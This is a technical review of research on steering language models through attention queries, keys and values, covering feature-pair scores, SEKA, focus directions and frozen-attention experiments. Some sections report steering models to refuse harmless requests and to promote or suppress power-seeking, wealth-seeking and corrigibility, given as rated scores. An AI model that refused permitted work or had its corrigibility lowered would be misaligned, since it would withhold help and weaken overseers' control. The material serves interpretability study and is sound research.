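The feature-pair sum that Kamath and colleagues use needs no chosen contrast, because its features come from sparse autoencoders. Let f_a(i) be the activity of feature a at token i and d_a its decoder vector after a linear approximation to normalisation. The score is then

s_ij = (1/√d_head) Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_b) + bias and error terms

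Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs matter most on a particular prompt.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and "No" when the prompt said red. The researchers expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this. They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word back to "banana":

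| Feature in the query, with "banana" in the key | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Red | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

Concordance heads signal that the property is plausible, and discordance heads signal that the statement is wrong. To test this, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" feature in the query-side input to these heads, leaving the prompt unchanged. Attention from the colour word to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

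So a "yellow" direction carried into these queries would have this effect only if "banana", or something similar, were in the context. Measuring the direction's length or its cosine with a re-estimated direction would not reveal that dependence.

Several feature pairs can contribute to an attention score at once. When Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", a "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature in the key. A feature for names of aunts and uncles in the query also interacts with the same feature in the key. The cross terms between these pairs are weak, so at least two independent matches contribute to the score. The query bias also interacts with name features, which makes these heads more likely to attend to names in any context.

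Kamath and colleagues also edited a feature in the query-key path alone. In the simpler "Aunt Sally" prompt, they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the key of "Sally" in 3% to 10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the edited ones.

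The sum explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on other tokens' scores, and the researchers still had to search by hand for pairs that suppress attention to those tokens. The error terms also obscure part of the computation. In a multiple-choice question, heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but the researchers couldn't trace where that feature came from because of reconstruction errors. The basic formula omits rotary embedding. All the evidence comes from case studies of one model, with no estimate of how much of a typical score the named features explain.

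### Learning which pairs matter

A dictionary trained on the residual stream includes many features that a given layer's attention doesn't use. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), a project from Lee Sharkey's stream of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, describes a way to learn only the features it does use. The researchers trained two sparse dictionaries on the normalised stream, one to produce the queries of all heads in a layer and the other to produce the keys. They trained them mainly to minimise the difference between the model's attention weights and those computed from the reconstructed queries and keys, with a penalty on the number of active features. Changes among scores so low that softmax reduces them to almost zero therefore barely affect the loss.

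The second stage selects pairs of query and key features. Multiplying their decoder vectors gives a matrix of how much each pair contributes to the attention score in each head. Large entries can be misleading because the two features may never occur in the same text, so the researchers trained a mask that removes as many entries as possible while preserving the attention weights.

The researchers used layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. Of about 69 million possible entries, the mask left between 25,000 and 51,000. Most of that reduction came from features that had stopped activating during training. In layer 10, only 270 query features and 466 key features were still active. Among active features, the researchers estimate the reduction at 80% to 90%. They suggest that attention may use surprisingly few features, but acknowledge that imperfect training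 could also explain the losses.

Replacing the true attention weights with the reconstructed ones preserved almost all of the model's performance, compared with setting the weights to zero. This is a fairly lenient test, because zeroing the weights did less damage than removing other components.

Earlier research would predict some of these pairs. In layer 10, a head known for copying names and another known for suppressing such copying both relied on a key feature that is active on names. Several query features paired with this key feature, including one active on titles such as those that precede a name. One key direction can therefore pair with several query directions, each relevant in different contexts. A different query feature, active on many tokens, paired with a key feature active only on the marker that opens the text. Heads often attend to this marker, which researchers call an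 attention sink, when they have nothing useful to copy.

Many other features and pairs remained hard to interpret. GPT-2 small has neither rotary embeddings nor shared keys. The table of possible pairs grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes, which could make the method computationally demanding in larger models.

### Training vectors to redirect attention

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025, *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*) trained query and key vectors for their effect on attention, without studying what the vectors represent. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and measured how much attention each head paid to that document while the model answered. Only 37 of the 672 heads put more than 10% of their attention on it. They ranked the heads by this share and steered the highest-ranked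 ones.

Each head had two trained vectors, d_Q, which was added to all its queries, and d_K, which was added to all its keys. The training objective was the head's total attention to the relevant document during the answer, and the model's weights stayed fixed. Adding the vectors at a strength of 0.3 in the top 20 heads raised exact-match accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, but a strength of 1 lowered it to 45.8%.

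When Zhu and colleagues used labels identifying the relevant document to shift attention directly in the top 20 heads, the gain was much larger, and accuracy reached 91.6%. They caution against comparing the two figures closely, because some of the other documents also contain a reasonable answer.

Much of the relevant document's extra attention came from the sink. Steering the top five heads at a strength of 0.2 raised the document's share of attention in the highest-ranked head from 21% to 31% and cut the sink's share from 11% to 3%. The combined share of the other 19 documents stayed at about 51%. This fits the training data, which contained the relevant document but none of the irrelevant ones. The objective rewarded any shift of attention from the sink and the instructions to the document, so training did not require the vectors to distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. Their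 selectivity probably comes from the heads' existing tendency to attend to relevant text.

It is also unclear whether d_K has any effect. In this model, adding the same shift to every key matters only if the software adds it before the rotary embedding, and the published formula shows no rotation. Repeating the test with d_Q alone would show whether d_K contributes to the result.

The benefits were small on HELMET, a collection of long-document tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested five models with steering strengths of 0.2 and −0.2 in 10 or 20 heads. With 32,000 tokens of context, the best of the four settings beat the unsteered average in all five models, but by only 0.04 to 0.74 points. With 64,000 tokens, the best setting beat the unsteered average in three models. Picking the best of four settings after seeing the results would often produce gains of this size by chance. Zhu and colleagues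 suggest that the best direction may depend on the task.

### Amplifying the keys of highlighted text

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the keys of text that a user has marked for emphasis. Their method, Spectral Editing Key Amplification (SEKA), learns its directions from short synthetic examples:

1. Take a sentence such as one about a manager who allocates capital, and present it alone, after a question that it answers, and after an unrelated question.
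2. Record the keys of the answer word, "capital", in all three versions.
3. Compute the covariance between the neutral and relevant keys, and between the neutral and irrelevant keys, and apply a singular value decomposition to each.
4. Build a projection P⁺ onto the leading directions of the first matrix and a projection P⁻ onto the trailing directions of the second.

When the model runs, each highlighted token's key becomes

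k′ = k + (g⁺ P⁺ k + g⁻ P⁻ k) / 2

where g⁺ and g⁻ set the strengths. The edit applies only to heads in which the relevant and irrelevant keys lie far enough apart, which are mostly in the middle and later layers.

This edit stretches part of each key, which multiplies that part's existing contribution to the score. Attention therefore rises if the contribution was positive and falls if it was negative. SEKA learns its directions by comparing keys only with other keys, so the directions contain no information about the contribution's sign. Tuning selected a positive g⁺ in most settings, but −0.5 for Gemma-3-12B on a pronoun-rewriting task.

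The clearest gains came on CounterFact, where a prompt states an old fact and then a new one that contradicts it. The score is the percentage of cases where the model gives the new fact's first token a higher probability than the old one's. The last column shows the scores for random directions applied in the same selected heads.

| Model | No steering | Asterisks around the new fact | SEKA | Random directions |
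|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

In four of the five models, random directions achieved between 79% and 95% of SEKA's gain. In those models, lengthening the highlighted keys in suitable heads therefore seems to account for most of the effect, regardless of direction. The learned directions matter more in Gemma-3-12B and on the pronoun task. On that task, random directions cut Gemma-3-12B's score from 93.9 to 47.3, while SEKA raised it to 97.7.

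The learned subspace can also be very broad. The chosen thresholds kept between 70% and 99.8% of the sum of the singular values, and at the upper end P⁺ probably leaves a typical key almost unchanged. SEKA would then be close to multiplying the whole key by a constant, so its success would be weak evidence of where relevance lies in head space.

SEKA adds little delay, at 0.03 seconds per prompt in a test where prompts averaged 4,362 tokens. PASTA, an earlier method that edits the attention weights after the model has computed them, added 1.03 seconds. But SEKA requires the user to mark the important text, and Li and colleagues tuned four settings separately for each model and task. An adaptive version, AdaSEKA, reduces the four settings to two by mixing four sets of directions according to their alignment with the last token's query. On the pronoun task, it raised Gemma-3-4B's score from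 41.3 without steering to 93.8, while standard SEKA reached 81.5.

### Locating a residual-stream direction

A researcher who has a direction r can use these tools to find out whether it lies in a head's matched subspace, on which side, and with which partner. Let r̄ again be the average change in the attention input per unit of steering. The share of the carried key direction that lies in the matched key subspace is

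Σ_m (v_m · W_K r̄)² / ‖W_K r̄‖²

where the sum runs over the components of ΔC that the researcher kept. In a head with 128 dimensions, a random vector has an average share of 7.8% in a subspace of rank 10 and 0.8% in one of rank 1. Mean differences from shuffled labels again provide a stricter baseline. A direction can have a long image in the keys and still have a low share, in which case the head reads the concept but does not use it for this particular match.

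Replacing W_K with W_Q and the v vectors with the u vectors gives the share on the query side. The two sides can differ completely. Suppose a head's score is the first coordinate of the query token's attention input times the second coordinate of the key token's. Adding the direction (0, 1) to the key token's input then affects the score, but adding it to the query token's input does not.

To identify the partner of a key-side direction, one maps it back to the stream on the query side:

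p = W_Qᵀ W_K r̄

Adding αr at token j changes the score it receives from token i by about α p · n(x_i) / √d_head. Features with the largest positive dot products with p would draw attention to the steered token when present in the query, and those with large negative dot products would push attention away. For a "banana" direction in a concordance head, yellow should be in the first group and red in the second. In a model with rotary embedding, p becomes W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K r̄, so it can change with the distance between the tokens. For a direction on the query side, W_Q and W_K swap places and the rotation reverses.

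The vectors from Zhu and colleagues allow a narrower comparison. If a direction for "use the provided documents", projected into a head's queries, has a high cosine with d_Q, it may work mainly by reducing attention to the sink. Finding that the opening tokens' keys score lower along the projected direction than the documents' keys do would confirm this.

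## Which path carries the behaviour: queries and keys, or values

A direction can lie in the subspace where a head matches queries with keys and still change behaviour mainly by another route, because adding it to the residual stream also shifts the head's values and the inputs to the MLPs. Researchers can steer the residual stream with one route blocked to measure how much of the effect depends on that route while the others stay open. They can also add a vector to the queries, keys or values alone to measure how much that route can change behaviour by itself. The two tests may give different results, since changing the attention pattern may be able to produce a behaviour that the residual-stream vector in practice produces through the values.

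### Freezing attention while steering

Cheng and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to refuse harmless requests. At one layer in each model, they computed the mean difference in activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then added this vector at every token of the prompt and the response. They gave the steered models 100 ordinary instructions and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The steered models refused 97% to 100% of the instructions, compared with at most 1% of such instructions without steering.

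To measure how much of this depended on attention, the researchers generated the responses again with the attention weights frozen. Each new token took two passes:

1. Run the model without steering on the prompt and the response so far, and record every head's attention weights.
2. Run it with steering on the same text, replace the attention weights in every layer with the recorded ones, and choose the most probable next token.

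The vector could still change the values, the MLPs and the final output, but not where any head attended. A separate experiment froze the values in the same way and left the attention weights free to change. The table gives the share of harmless instructions that each model refused.

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with nothing blocked | 100% | 97% | 98% |
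| Attention weights frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Direct effect on values removed | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing attention lowered the refusal rate by 3, 11 and 5 percentage points, while freezing the values lowered it by 57, 96 and 47. Since the unsteered models refuse almost nothing, each drop is roughly the share of the whole steering effect that was lost.

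The losses from blocking different paths don't add up to 100%, because a signal can pass through a value and then an MLP, and blocking either one stops it. In Llama, freezing the values caused a loss of 96 points, and removing the direct effect on the MLPs caused a loss of 50.

Counting refusals can also miss partial losses. If steering pushes a model well past the point where it refuses, freezing attention could remove a good part of the push and barely change the number of refusals. The 3% loss in Gemma therefore shows that the model can refuse nearly as often without the attention changes, but not that attention carried 3% of the push.

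The frozen weights also come from a pass that includes the response so far. Once the steered model has written "I cannot", those words affect attention in the unsteered pass as well. The experiment therefore removes the vector's direct effect on attention but keeps the effect of the text that steering has already produced.

A separate analysis is consistent with the freezing results. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the steered output. Among the strongest 100 connections in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen, almost none led into queries or keys. Most led into values, MLPs or the final output.

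### The steering value vector

The value path has a simple form when every token receives the same vector. If one adds αr to the stream, the head's output at token i gains

c_i W_O W_V (γ ⊙ r), where c_i = Σ_j A_ij α / RMS(x_j + αr)

Cheng and colleagues call W_O W_V (γ ⊙ r) the head's steering value vector. Its direction is the same for every prompt, so only its strength, c_i, varies.

The attention weights enter this formula only through c_i, and they have little effect on it. If all tokens had the same RMS, c_i would equal α / RMS however the head spread its attention, because the weights sum to one. Suppose α is 1 and a head attends to two tokens, one with an RMS of 2 and the other with an RMS of 4. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, c_i is 0.45. Swapping the weights lowers it only to 0.30.

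Steering every token makes the measured effect of attention likely to be small. The values add nearly the same vector to a head's output wherever the head attends, and much of the shift in the keys is common to all tokens, so softmax cancels that part. If only the response is steered, as in Panickssery and colleagues' work, a head that moves 30% of its attention to steered tokens picks up three times as much of the value shift as a head that gives them 10%. Freezing attention could then reduce the steering effect much more.

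To test the steering value vectors directly, the researchers subtracted the normalised vector from the input of every value projection during steering. This removes the direct contribution of r but keeps the changes that reach the values through earlier heads and MLPs. Refusals fell by 35 points in Gemma, 86 in Llama and 17 in Qwen. The direct contribution accounts for about 61% of the loss from freezing values in Gemma and 90% in Llama, but only 36% in Qwen. In Qwen, removing the direct effect on the MLPs lowered refusals by 60 points, more than freezing all the values did. The evidence for a direct value path is strong in Llama and weak in Qwen, where the MLPs matter at least as much.

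The steering value vectors also help to interpret a direction. The researchers multiplied each vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens' scores the vector raises most (the logit lens). For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". The raw mean-difference vector in Llama gave no recognisable words about refusal or harm, but the steering value vectors of some of its heads did. The researchers selected these examples from the top 20 tokens, and some heads gave nothing coherent. In one Gemma head, the vector pointed the opposite way, so that head partly offset the steering.

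The route does not seem to depend on how one obtains the vector. Cheng and colleagues also trained two refusal vectors each for Gemma and Llama by gradient descent. The three vectors in each model had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more.

These results cover one behaviour and one layer per model, the layer where steering worked best. Refusal may be unusually easy to produce without attention, because a model can refuse a harmless request with a stock phrase that requires no particular information from the prompt.

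### Adding a vector to one projection

Sinii and colleagues studied a behaviour that seems more likely to need information from the prompt, namely solving mathematical problems. Among the vectors that they trained by reinforcement learning was one for the stream just before the final layer. Only one attention block and one MLP then stand between the vector and the output, so they could try each entry point in turn:

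1. Add the vector before the layer, as in training, so that it reaches everything.
2. Add it after attention, so that only the MLP and the output receive it.
3. Add it after the whole layer, so that it reaches only the output.
4. Add it to the input of a single query, key or value projection in one head.

The score was mean accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. In the single-projection runs, accuracy stayed near the level of the second setting even where the projection made no difference, so the vector appears to have entered the stream after attention in those runs too. The runs tested whether one projection could supply the missing part of the gain.

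| Entry point | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| After attention | Keeps over half of the gain | Keeps about 70% of the gain |
| After the whole layer | About as good as a vector trained for the last layer's output | About as good as a vector trained for the last layer's output |
| One query or key projection | Little further effect | Little further effect |
| One value projection | One value head restores the full gain, the others add little | None restores the full gain |

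In Qwen, the missing part of the gain came through a single value projection. Every token receives the vector, so this projection adds nearly the same vector to the stream whatever the attention weights are, as a steering value vector does. Adding that projected vector after attention could give the same result. Sinii and colleagues confirmed that attention was unnecessary by training a new vector at that point, which reached a mean accuracy of 38.8%, matching the original.

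The results for Llama are less clear. When no single projection restored the gain, the researchers steered whole heads, first one at a time and then all except one. No single head accounted for the difference, which suggests that several heads contribute together. However, a vector trained after attention reached 19.9% accuracy, indistinguishable from the original vector's. The model can therefore reach the same accuracy without the vector passing through attention, but the original vector may still have worked through attention.

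Testing one head at a time can also miss a joint effect. If steering works by slightly redirecting attention in ten heads, changing the queries of any one of them may do almost nothing. This is of little concern for Qwen, because one value projection was enough to restore the gain, but queries and keys could still play a role in Llama.

Another difficulty is that this test may shift the input to a query projection more or less than ordinary steering would. The published formula adds the trained vector to the attention input after normalisation, whereas a vector added to the residual stream would first be divided by the RMS and scaled by the gain.

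Attention also has the least opportunity to help in the final layer, because information that a head fetches there can pass through only one more MLP before the output. When attention changes in a middle layer, later heads can use what the first head fetched. These late vectors also work partly by favouring particular words, which requires no new information from the context. The vector for the last layer's output in Qwen mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt of the unsteered model produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector before the final layer made the same word more likely, along with words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin comments in program code.

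### Steering queries and values separately

In their DISCO experiments, Torop and colleagues steered LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with the query vectors alone, the value vectors alone, or both. They promoted and suppressed the traits of power seeking, wealth seeking and corrigibility. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 4 for how strongly it showed the trait. On TruthfulQA, they measured how often the model chose the correct one of two answers, and what percentage of its open-ended answers were both true and informative.

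| Test | LLaMA: none | LLaMA: queries | LLaMA: values | LLaMA: both | Gemma: none | Gemma: queries | Gemma: values | Gemma: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| Suppress power-seeking | 1.83 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| Promote corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 3.49 | 1.56 | 2.66 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
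| Suppress corrigibility | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Promote wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Suppress wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| TruthfulQA, two choices (%) | 72.0 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 87.7 |
| TruthfulQA, free answers (%) | 46.1 | 65.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 86.4 |

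Query vectors alone can change behaviour. They moved every score in the intended direction, and in LLaMA they raised corrigibility from 1.94 to 3.29. Luo and colleagues later repeated query steering on the same model, applying the vectors in all heads. Their scores were close to the original results, at 2.55 for power-seeking, 2.06 for wealth-seeking and 3.22 for corrigibility.

Steering values worked better than steering queries in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Averaged over the six trait tests, steering queries shifted LLaMA's score by 0.57 in the intended direction, and steering values shifted it by 0.75. For Gemma, the shifts were 0.31 and 0.72, and most of the query effect came from promoting corrigibility. Query steering raised Gemma's scores for seeking power and wealth by only about 0.1.

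Steering both routes beat steering the better one alone in 11 of the 16 comparisons and tied in one, so queries often add something that the values don't.

The value result has the same explanation as the steering value vector. Adding one vector to all of a head's values adds that vector to the head's output, wherever the head attends, as DISCO states in its first proposition. Value steering therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream after attention.

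### Multiple choice and free answers

On TruthfulQA, steering LLaMA's queries worked better than steering its values when the model chose between a true and a false answer (84.4% against 79.0% accuracy), but worse when it answered freely (65.8% against 83.1%). Gemma showed the same pattern, but its multiple-choice difference, 86.8% against 86.0%, is two of the 243 test questions.

Torop and colleagues suggest that the format of the question explains the reversal. A multiple-choice prompt contains both answers, so a query vector can draw attention toward the true one. When the question is open-ended, the prompt contains neither answer and a query vector has less relevant text to draw attention toward, although later layers may still recall the answer from the model's weights.

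Splitting the free-answer score into its two parts makes the weakness of query steering clearer.

| Free answers | LLaMA: true | LLaMA: informative | Gemma: true | Gemma: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80.7% | 65.0% | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| Queries | 71.6% | 92.6% | 79.8% | 94.2% |
| Values | 85.2% | 96.7% | 84.8% | 95.9% |
| Both | 83.5% | 95.9% | 87.2% | 97.1% |

Query steering raised the combined score because the models gave more informative answers. The share of true answers fell by 9 points in LLaMA and 5 in Gemma. Replying "I don't know" counts as true but uninformative, so a model can improve its combined score by answering more often, even if it also makes more errors. Steering the value vectors produced the same increase in informativeness without clearly reducing the share of true answers. With 243 questions, differences of two or three points in this table could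 easily be due to chance, but the 9-point fall in LLaMA is larger than that.

The two formats also used different vectors and strengths. The researchers computed the mean difference from questions followed by the letter of the right or wrong option for multiple choice, and from whole true and false answers for free answers. The reversal may partly reflect how well each set of examples isolates truthfulness in the queries, as well as what the prompt contains.

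### Removing the directions along which keys vary

A query vector u changes attention only if the keys differ along it. Luo and colleagues tested how much of a query vector's effect depends on the directions in which a head's keys vary most. Their procedure, the key-invariant projection, has four steps:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of mathematics, instructions, physical common sense and reading comprehension, and record the keys.
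2. For each head, subtract the mean key and find the perpendicular directions e_1, e_2, … that hold the most variance, from largest to smallest.
3. Remove the first p of these from the query vector, which leaves u − Σ_m (e_m · u) e_m.
4. Steer with the remainder, and repeat with larger values of p.

Steering had largely disappeared once the removed directions accounted for as little as 20% of the variance.

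The size of this drop is informative. The variance of the amounts that u adds to the attention scores is

(α² / d_head) Σ_m λ_m (e_m · u)²

where λ_m is the variance of the keys along e_m. If u were spread evenly over all the directions, removing 20% of the key variance would remove 20% of this sum, and the typical change in a score would shrink by only about 11%. For steering to disappear, either u must lie disproportionately along the leading directions or the behaviour must depend mainly on them. Since a few directions hold most of the variance in each head, 20% may correspond to only one or two.

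These leading directions probably separate broad kinds of tokens, because they explain much of the variation in ordinary text. Query steering may therefore work more by shifting attention between large groups of tokens than by picking out tokens that express a concept. The trained vectors of Zhu and colleagues shifted attention in this way, drawing much of the extra attention from the marker at the start of the text. This mechanism would also explain why, in the same experiment, the model's performance on unrelated tasks recovered as the steering effect vanished.

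The 20% result comes from TruthfulQA. Torop and colleagues found that the gain from query steering on the benchmark's free-form answers came entirely from informativeness. If the same was true here, the projection may have removed the model's greater readiness to answer, and a vector for another behaviour may not rely on the same part of the key space.

### Scaling keys and scaling values

Editing the keys of chosen tokens can also change behaviour. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) multiply the cached keys of a user's instructions by a factor α_K of at least 1. They report that this was more effective than multiplying the values by a factor α_V, so they leave the values unchanged.

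Scaling a token's key multiplies its attention score, so the effect depends on the score's sign, as it does in SEKA. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a weight of 0.67. Scaling its key by 1.5 raises its score to 3 and its weight to 0.84, which lowers the other tokens' weights. Scaling its value by 1.5 leaves the weights unchanged but makes the head copy 1.5 times as much from that token. This increases the total output, and Kang and Kim note that correcting for the increase would need an extra step, whereas softmax rescales the weights automatically. Rotary position embedding doesn't interfere with key scaling, because rotating a vector and multiplying it by a number give the same result in either order.

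Their full method, DIRECTER, limits the edit at each step of generation. It takes the most probable token under steering and checks that token's probability in the unsteered model. If the probability is too low, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again, and it drops the edit if nothing passes. The average of seven scores for following instructions, formatting answers and solving problems rose from 70.0 to 76.5. That gain is for the whole method, so it doesn't measure the advantage of keys over values.

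The cache-editing results of Belitsky and colleagues and of Pustovit, described earlier, favoured values. Those researchers wanted to add something the prompt did not contain, such as a habit of reasoning in steps or a style of coding. An instruction is already in the prompt, so the model only has to give it more weight, and keys suit that purpose. But scaling a key introduces no new direction, so the comparison provides little evidence about feature directions.

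### Whether the results conflict

Attention seems to hardly matter in the experiments on refusal and mathematics, but the query experiments suggest that it can change behaviour a great deal. The results can differ because the refusal and mathematics experiments trace where the effect of a residual vector goes, while the query experiments test what a vector can do when the researcher deliberately places it in the queries.

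Steering strength could account for much of the difference. A vector added to the residual stream shifts both queries and values, so its strength must stay low enough for the values, well below what could be applied to the queries alone. Suppose the query shift at this lower strength multiplies the ratio of two tokens' attention weights by 1.3. At five times the strength, it would multiply the ratio by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. Freezing attention might therefore barely change the steering effect at the lower strength, even though the same direction could have a large effect through the queries at the higher one.

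Cheng and colleagues came close to testing attention on its own by freezing the values. Steering could still redirect attention among the unsteered values, as a query vector does. Llama then refused only 1% of requests, so redirecting attention was not enough to produce refusal at that strength, even though steering could still affect the MLPs directly. But freezing the values in every layer also prevents later heads from passing on the effects of earlier changes in attention. Ordinary query steering doesn't prevent this, so the result is not a fair measure of what a query vector could do.

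The behaviours also differ in how much they depend on the context. Refusing, or starting an answer with "To", requires little from the context, and a fixed vector added after attention can produce it. Choosing between two answers in the prompt requires the model to favour one part of the context over another, and query steering did best there. If this difference matters, freezing attention should weaken steering more when the goal is to make a model pick an option or follow an instruction than when the goal is to make it refuse. Corrigibility does not clearly fit this pattern, since query steering promoted it better than value steering in LLaMA but not in Gemma.

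These results give little reason to expect that carrying a refusal direction like those of Cheng and colleagues into the queries at its original strength would reproduce the behaviour. They don't rule out success at a higher strength, or for a behaviour that depends on selecting from the prompt. A direct test would use one model, one middle layer and one behaviour, such as corrigibility in LLaMA 3.1 8B. The researcher would steer the residual stream with attention frozen, then add only the carried direction to the queries, first at the same strength and then at several times that strength. If freezing attention barely weakened the steering effect but the stronger query vector still raised corrigibility, strength would explain the difference. If the query vector failed at every strength but a re-estimated one worked, the problem would be the carried direction.

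## Testing whether a transferred direction still works

A vector can look right inside a head and still leave the model's answers unchanged, so a researcher has to test it by adding it while the model runs and comparing the result with suitable controls. The best behaviour for a first test is harmless and easy to score, such as wrapping the whole answer in double quotation marks, which a short program can detect by checking the first and last characters. Luo and colleagues used this behaviour to test steering over long texts.

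### Setting up the test

The procedure below steers queries, since much of a shift applied to every key can cancel in the softmax.

1. Write several hundred ordinary questions in two versions, with and without an instruction to put the whole answer in double quotation marks.
2. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets. The training set supplies the directions, the validation set decides the layer, heads and strength, and the test set supplies only the final scores. Torop and colleagues divided their data in this way.
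3. Record the residual stream and the unrotated queries at the last token of each training prompt, and use them to compute r, the carried direction and each head's re-estimated direction as described earlier.
4. Run the model on the test questions without the instruction, once for each condition, and count the quoted answers.
5. Repeat step 4 with prompts that contain the instruction somewhere the unsteered model often overlooks it, such as the middle of a long document.

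Query steering can only redirect attention within the prompt, so a vector that succeeds in step 5 but fails in step 4 helps the model find an instruction that is already there but can't replace a missing one. The retained-length and cosine checks described earlier are worth running before step 4 because they take almost no compute.

There are six conditions: no steering, r added to the residual stream, the carried direction, the re-estimated direction, random head-space vectors of equal length, and the part of r in the head's null space. The last of these takes some care. Write g = γ ⊙ r for the direction after the gain. Its null-space part for one head's queries is

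g₀ = g − W_Qᵀ (W_Q W_Qᵀ)⁻¹ W_Q g

Since W_Q g₀ = 0, adding g₀ only to the input of that query projection must leave the queries unchanged, apart from rounding. Any other result means the code has an error.

One can also divide g₀ by the gain, coordinate by coordinate, and add the result to the residual stream. The added vector still can't push this head's queries in a new direction, but it reaches the head's keys and values, the other heads and the MLPs. Stacking W_Q, W_K and W_V before computing the null-space part extends the restriction to the head's keys and values. About 97% of a typical direction's squared length lies in the null space of one head's query projection, so the vector computed from W_Q alone will often produce the behaviour almost as well as r. If it does, the behaviour doesn't depend on r reaching this head's queries.

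| Result on the test set | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| r fails in the residual stream | There is no working direction to transfer |
| Carried and re-estimated directions work, random vectors fail | The direction transfers to these queries |
| Only the re-estimated direction works | The queries can produce the behaviour, but carrying r over distorted or lost it |
| Only the carried direction works | The re-estimated direction is noisy or tracks something else |
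| Random vectors work about as well | Disturbing attention is enough, whatever the direction |
| r works, but both query vectors fail | The behaviour depends on values, MLPs or other heads, or the query vectors were too weak |

Random vectors can produce much of the same effect as a chosen direction. In the key-amplification experiments of Li and colleagues, random directions in well-chosen heads achieved most of the gain in four of five models. Matching random vectors to the transferred one only by length is also a weak control, because a random vector may lie along a direction in which the head's keys hardly vary. A stricter control rescales each random vector until it typically changes the attention scores as much as the transferred vector does.

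### Decoding, attention and behaviour

A transferred direction can support three separate claims, each with its own measurement:

| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The concept is decodable in head space | Accuracy of a mean-difference classifier on queries from new prompts |
| The vector changes attention | Share of attention that moves between tokens when the text is held fixed |
| The vector changes behaviour | Share of answers in quotation marks |

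The steered and unsteered runs have to process the same response when measuring attention. Otherwise, part of the difference comes from the words that steering produced. If a head's weights go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it has moved 20% of its attention.

Decodability is the weakest of the three claims, because the heads where a concept is easiest to decode aren't necessarily the ones through which it affects the model's output. Torop and colleagues found that a larger share of query and value spaces than of head outputs separated their four concepts well, and took this as a reason to steer queries and values. Luo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which heads to steer for TruthfulQA. One ranked heads by how accurately their queries separated true from false examples, and the other by how strongly the steering vector disturbed their attention on ordinary tasks. Steering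 the heads chosen by the second ranking changed the answers more.

A change in attention doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour either. The newly attended tokens may contain nothing useful, or later heads may compensate.

Adding a vector tests only whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) also tests whether features are necessary, by deleting them and measuring the loss in performance. To test this in the quotation-mark example, one would remove the queries' component along the transferred direction on prompts that contain the instruction. If the model still uses quotation marks, it has another way of following the instruction.

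Their work also suggests a baseline for the size of the effect. They compare an edit's effect with that of replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that differs only in the relevant attribute. Here, the equivalent is to give the chosen heads the queries they would have had if the instruction had been in the prompt. If this has no effect, these queries alone don't normally produce the behaviour, even if adding a strong vector to them can.

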